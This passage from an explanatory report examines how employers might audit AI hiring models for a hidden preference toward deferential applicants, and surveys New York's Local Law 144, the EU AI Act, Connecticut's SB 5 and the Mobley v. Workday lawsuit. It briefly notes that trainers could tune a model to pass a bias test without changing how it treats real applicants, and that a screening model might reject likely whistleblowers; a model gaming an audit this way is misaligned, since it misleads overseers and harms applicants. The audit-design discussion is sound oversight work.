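The main result is the difference in score between agreement and justified opposition. The version in which her opposition is mistaken helps explain that difference. If a model marks down mistaken opposition much more than justified opposition, it is at least partly responding to the quality of her judgment, but if it marks down both equally, it is probably responding to the opposition itself. The version with no incident shows whether any mention of false accounts lowers the score.

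For example, the employer could prepare 200 pairs of applications matched in length and tone. Say the applicant who opposed the director scores three points lower out of 100 on average, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 12. The standard error is 12/√200, or about 0.85, so the gap is about 3.5 standard errors from zero. Scoring reworded copies of the same applications would show how much style alone changes the scores.

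Other audits suggest that the employer should use its real instructions and company description, since Karvonen and Marks found gaps that appeared only when they included such details. They also suggest that the employer should make the model choose between the two applicants, presented in both orders, because scores alone can hide a preference.

The employer would then repeat the test after each retraining. A gap that grew from one point to three and then five would reveal drift that may not show up in a validity coefficient. Whoever trains the model should not see the test applications, and some should be new each time. Otherwise they could adjust the model to pass the test without changing how it treats real applicants.

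In this test, a general language model might well favor a story about standing up to a dishonest boss, while a model trained on an employer's trusted staff might not. Passing would not prove that deference has no effect on a model's ratings, because few real applications describe a dispute with a superior, and the model may rely on tone instead.

The stories would be useless for a model that scores computer games. The employer could instead compare the original scores of staff whose objections a later review upheld with those of colleagues hired for the same job in the same year. With only about ten cases a year, the comparison would be rough.

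### New York, the European Union and Connecticut

The best-known legal check is New York City's Local Law 144. It bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool without a bias audit and the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *AEDT FAQ*. The city has enforced it since July 5, 2023. An independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity every year, and the employer must publish a summary, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The main duties the firm lists do not include a minimum ratio.

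The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human's conclusion. An employer that gives a score the same weight as each of several other factors may therefore fall outside the law, even if the score decides many borderline cases.

Enforcement was weak at first. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the law's first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective". When auditors phoned the city's helpline about these tools, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

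The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and its new commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act is broader, treating many AI systems used in employment as "high-risk". ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* lists recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and performance monitoring among the uses the Act covers. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains.

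The same amendments widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could remove an obstacle to several of the repairs above, because a developer can't measure or penalise a racial gap without some information about race.

Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, which the governor signed in May 2026, mainly requires disclosure. According to the law firm Ogletree, employers must give notice when they use AI tools in employment decisions, and can't use the tool as a defence against a discrimination claim. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the employment rules apply to systems deployed on or after October 1, 2027, and that they don't require a risk assessment or address "algorithmic discrimination".

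The Connecticut law also protects employees of certain AI developers who report safety risks. It may do little to help an applicant whom a screening model rejects because she seems likely to report such risks.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important American lawsuit about AI screening is against Workday, whose software many large employers use. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, filed it in 2023. He alleges that employers using Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

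On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the recent additions to the lawsuit against Workday (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

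She also allowed a claim that Workday's software screens people out using "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in their employment history. This is close to proxy learning, although the court has not decided whether the software did it. Workday says the claims are false and that its technology uses only job qualifications, not protected traits. But a model that marks down employment gaps may still penalise people who have been ill.

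On November 10 Workday asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim, and to refuse class status for the other claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the group. Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

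That comparison is weak evidence of whether the features changed anyone's chances, because employers reject or ignore most applicants anyway. To find out, someone would have to compare rejection rates for similar applicants with and without each feature. The judge will hear both matters on March 9, 2027.

### Why a deference score could pass an audit

*Null Compliance* (2024) points out that New York's audits measure only disparate impact by race and gender. A model can select strongly for deference without creating a racial or gender gap.

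Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and neither sex is more honest or more deferential than the other. If an employer uses the trust score from the earlier example to select the top tenth, it will select about 100 of each. The impact ratio is about 1, even though the score selects much more strongly for deference than for integrity.

The audit could reveal a problem if men and women differed in deference. If women in this pool were 0.3 standard deviations less deferential on average, their scores would be about 0.18 standard deviations lower. A cut-off that passed 10% of the men would then pass about 7.2% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.72. The employer might respond by removing questions or adding a penalty until both groups passed at the same rate, but the model could still choose the most deferential people of each sex.
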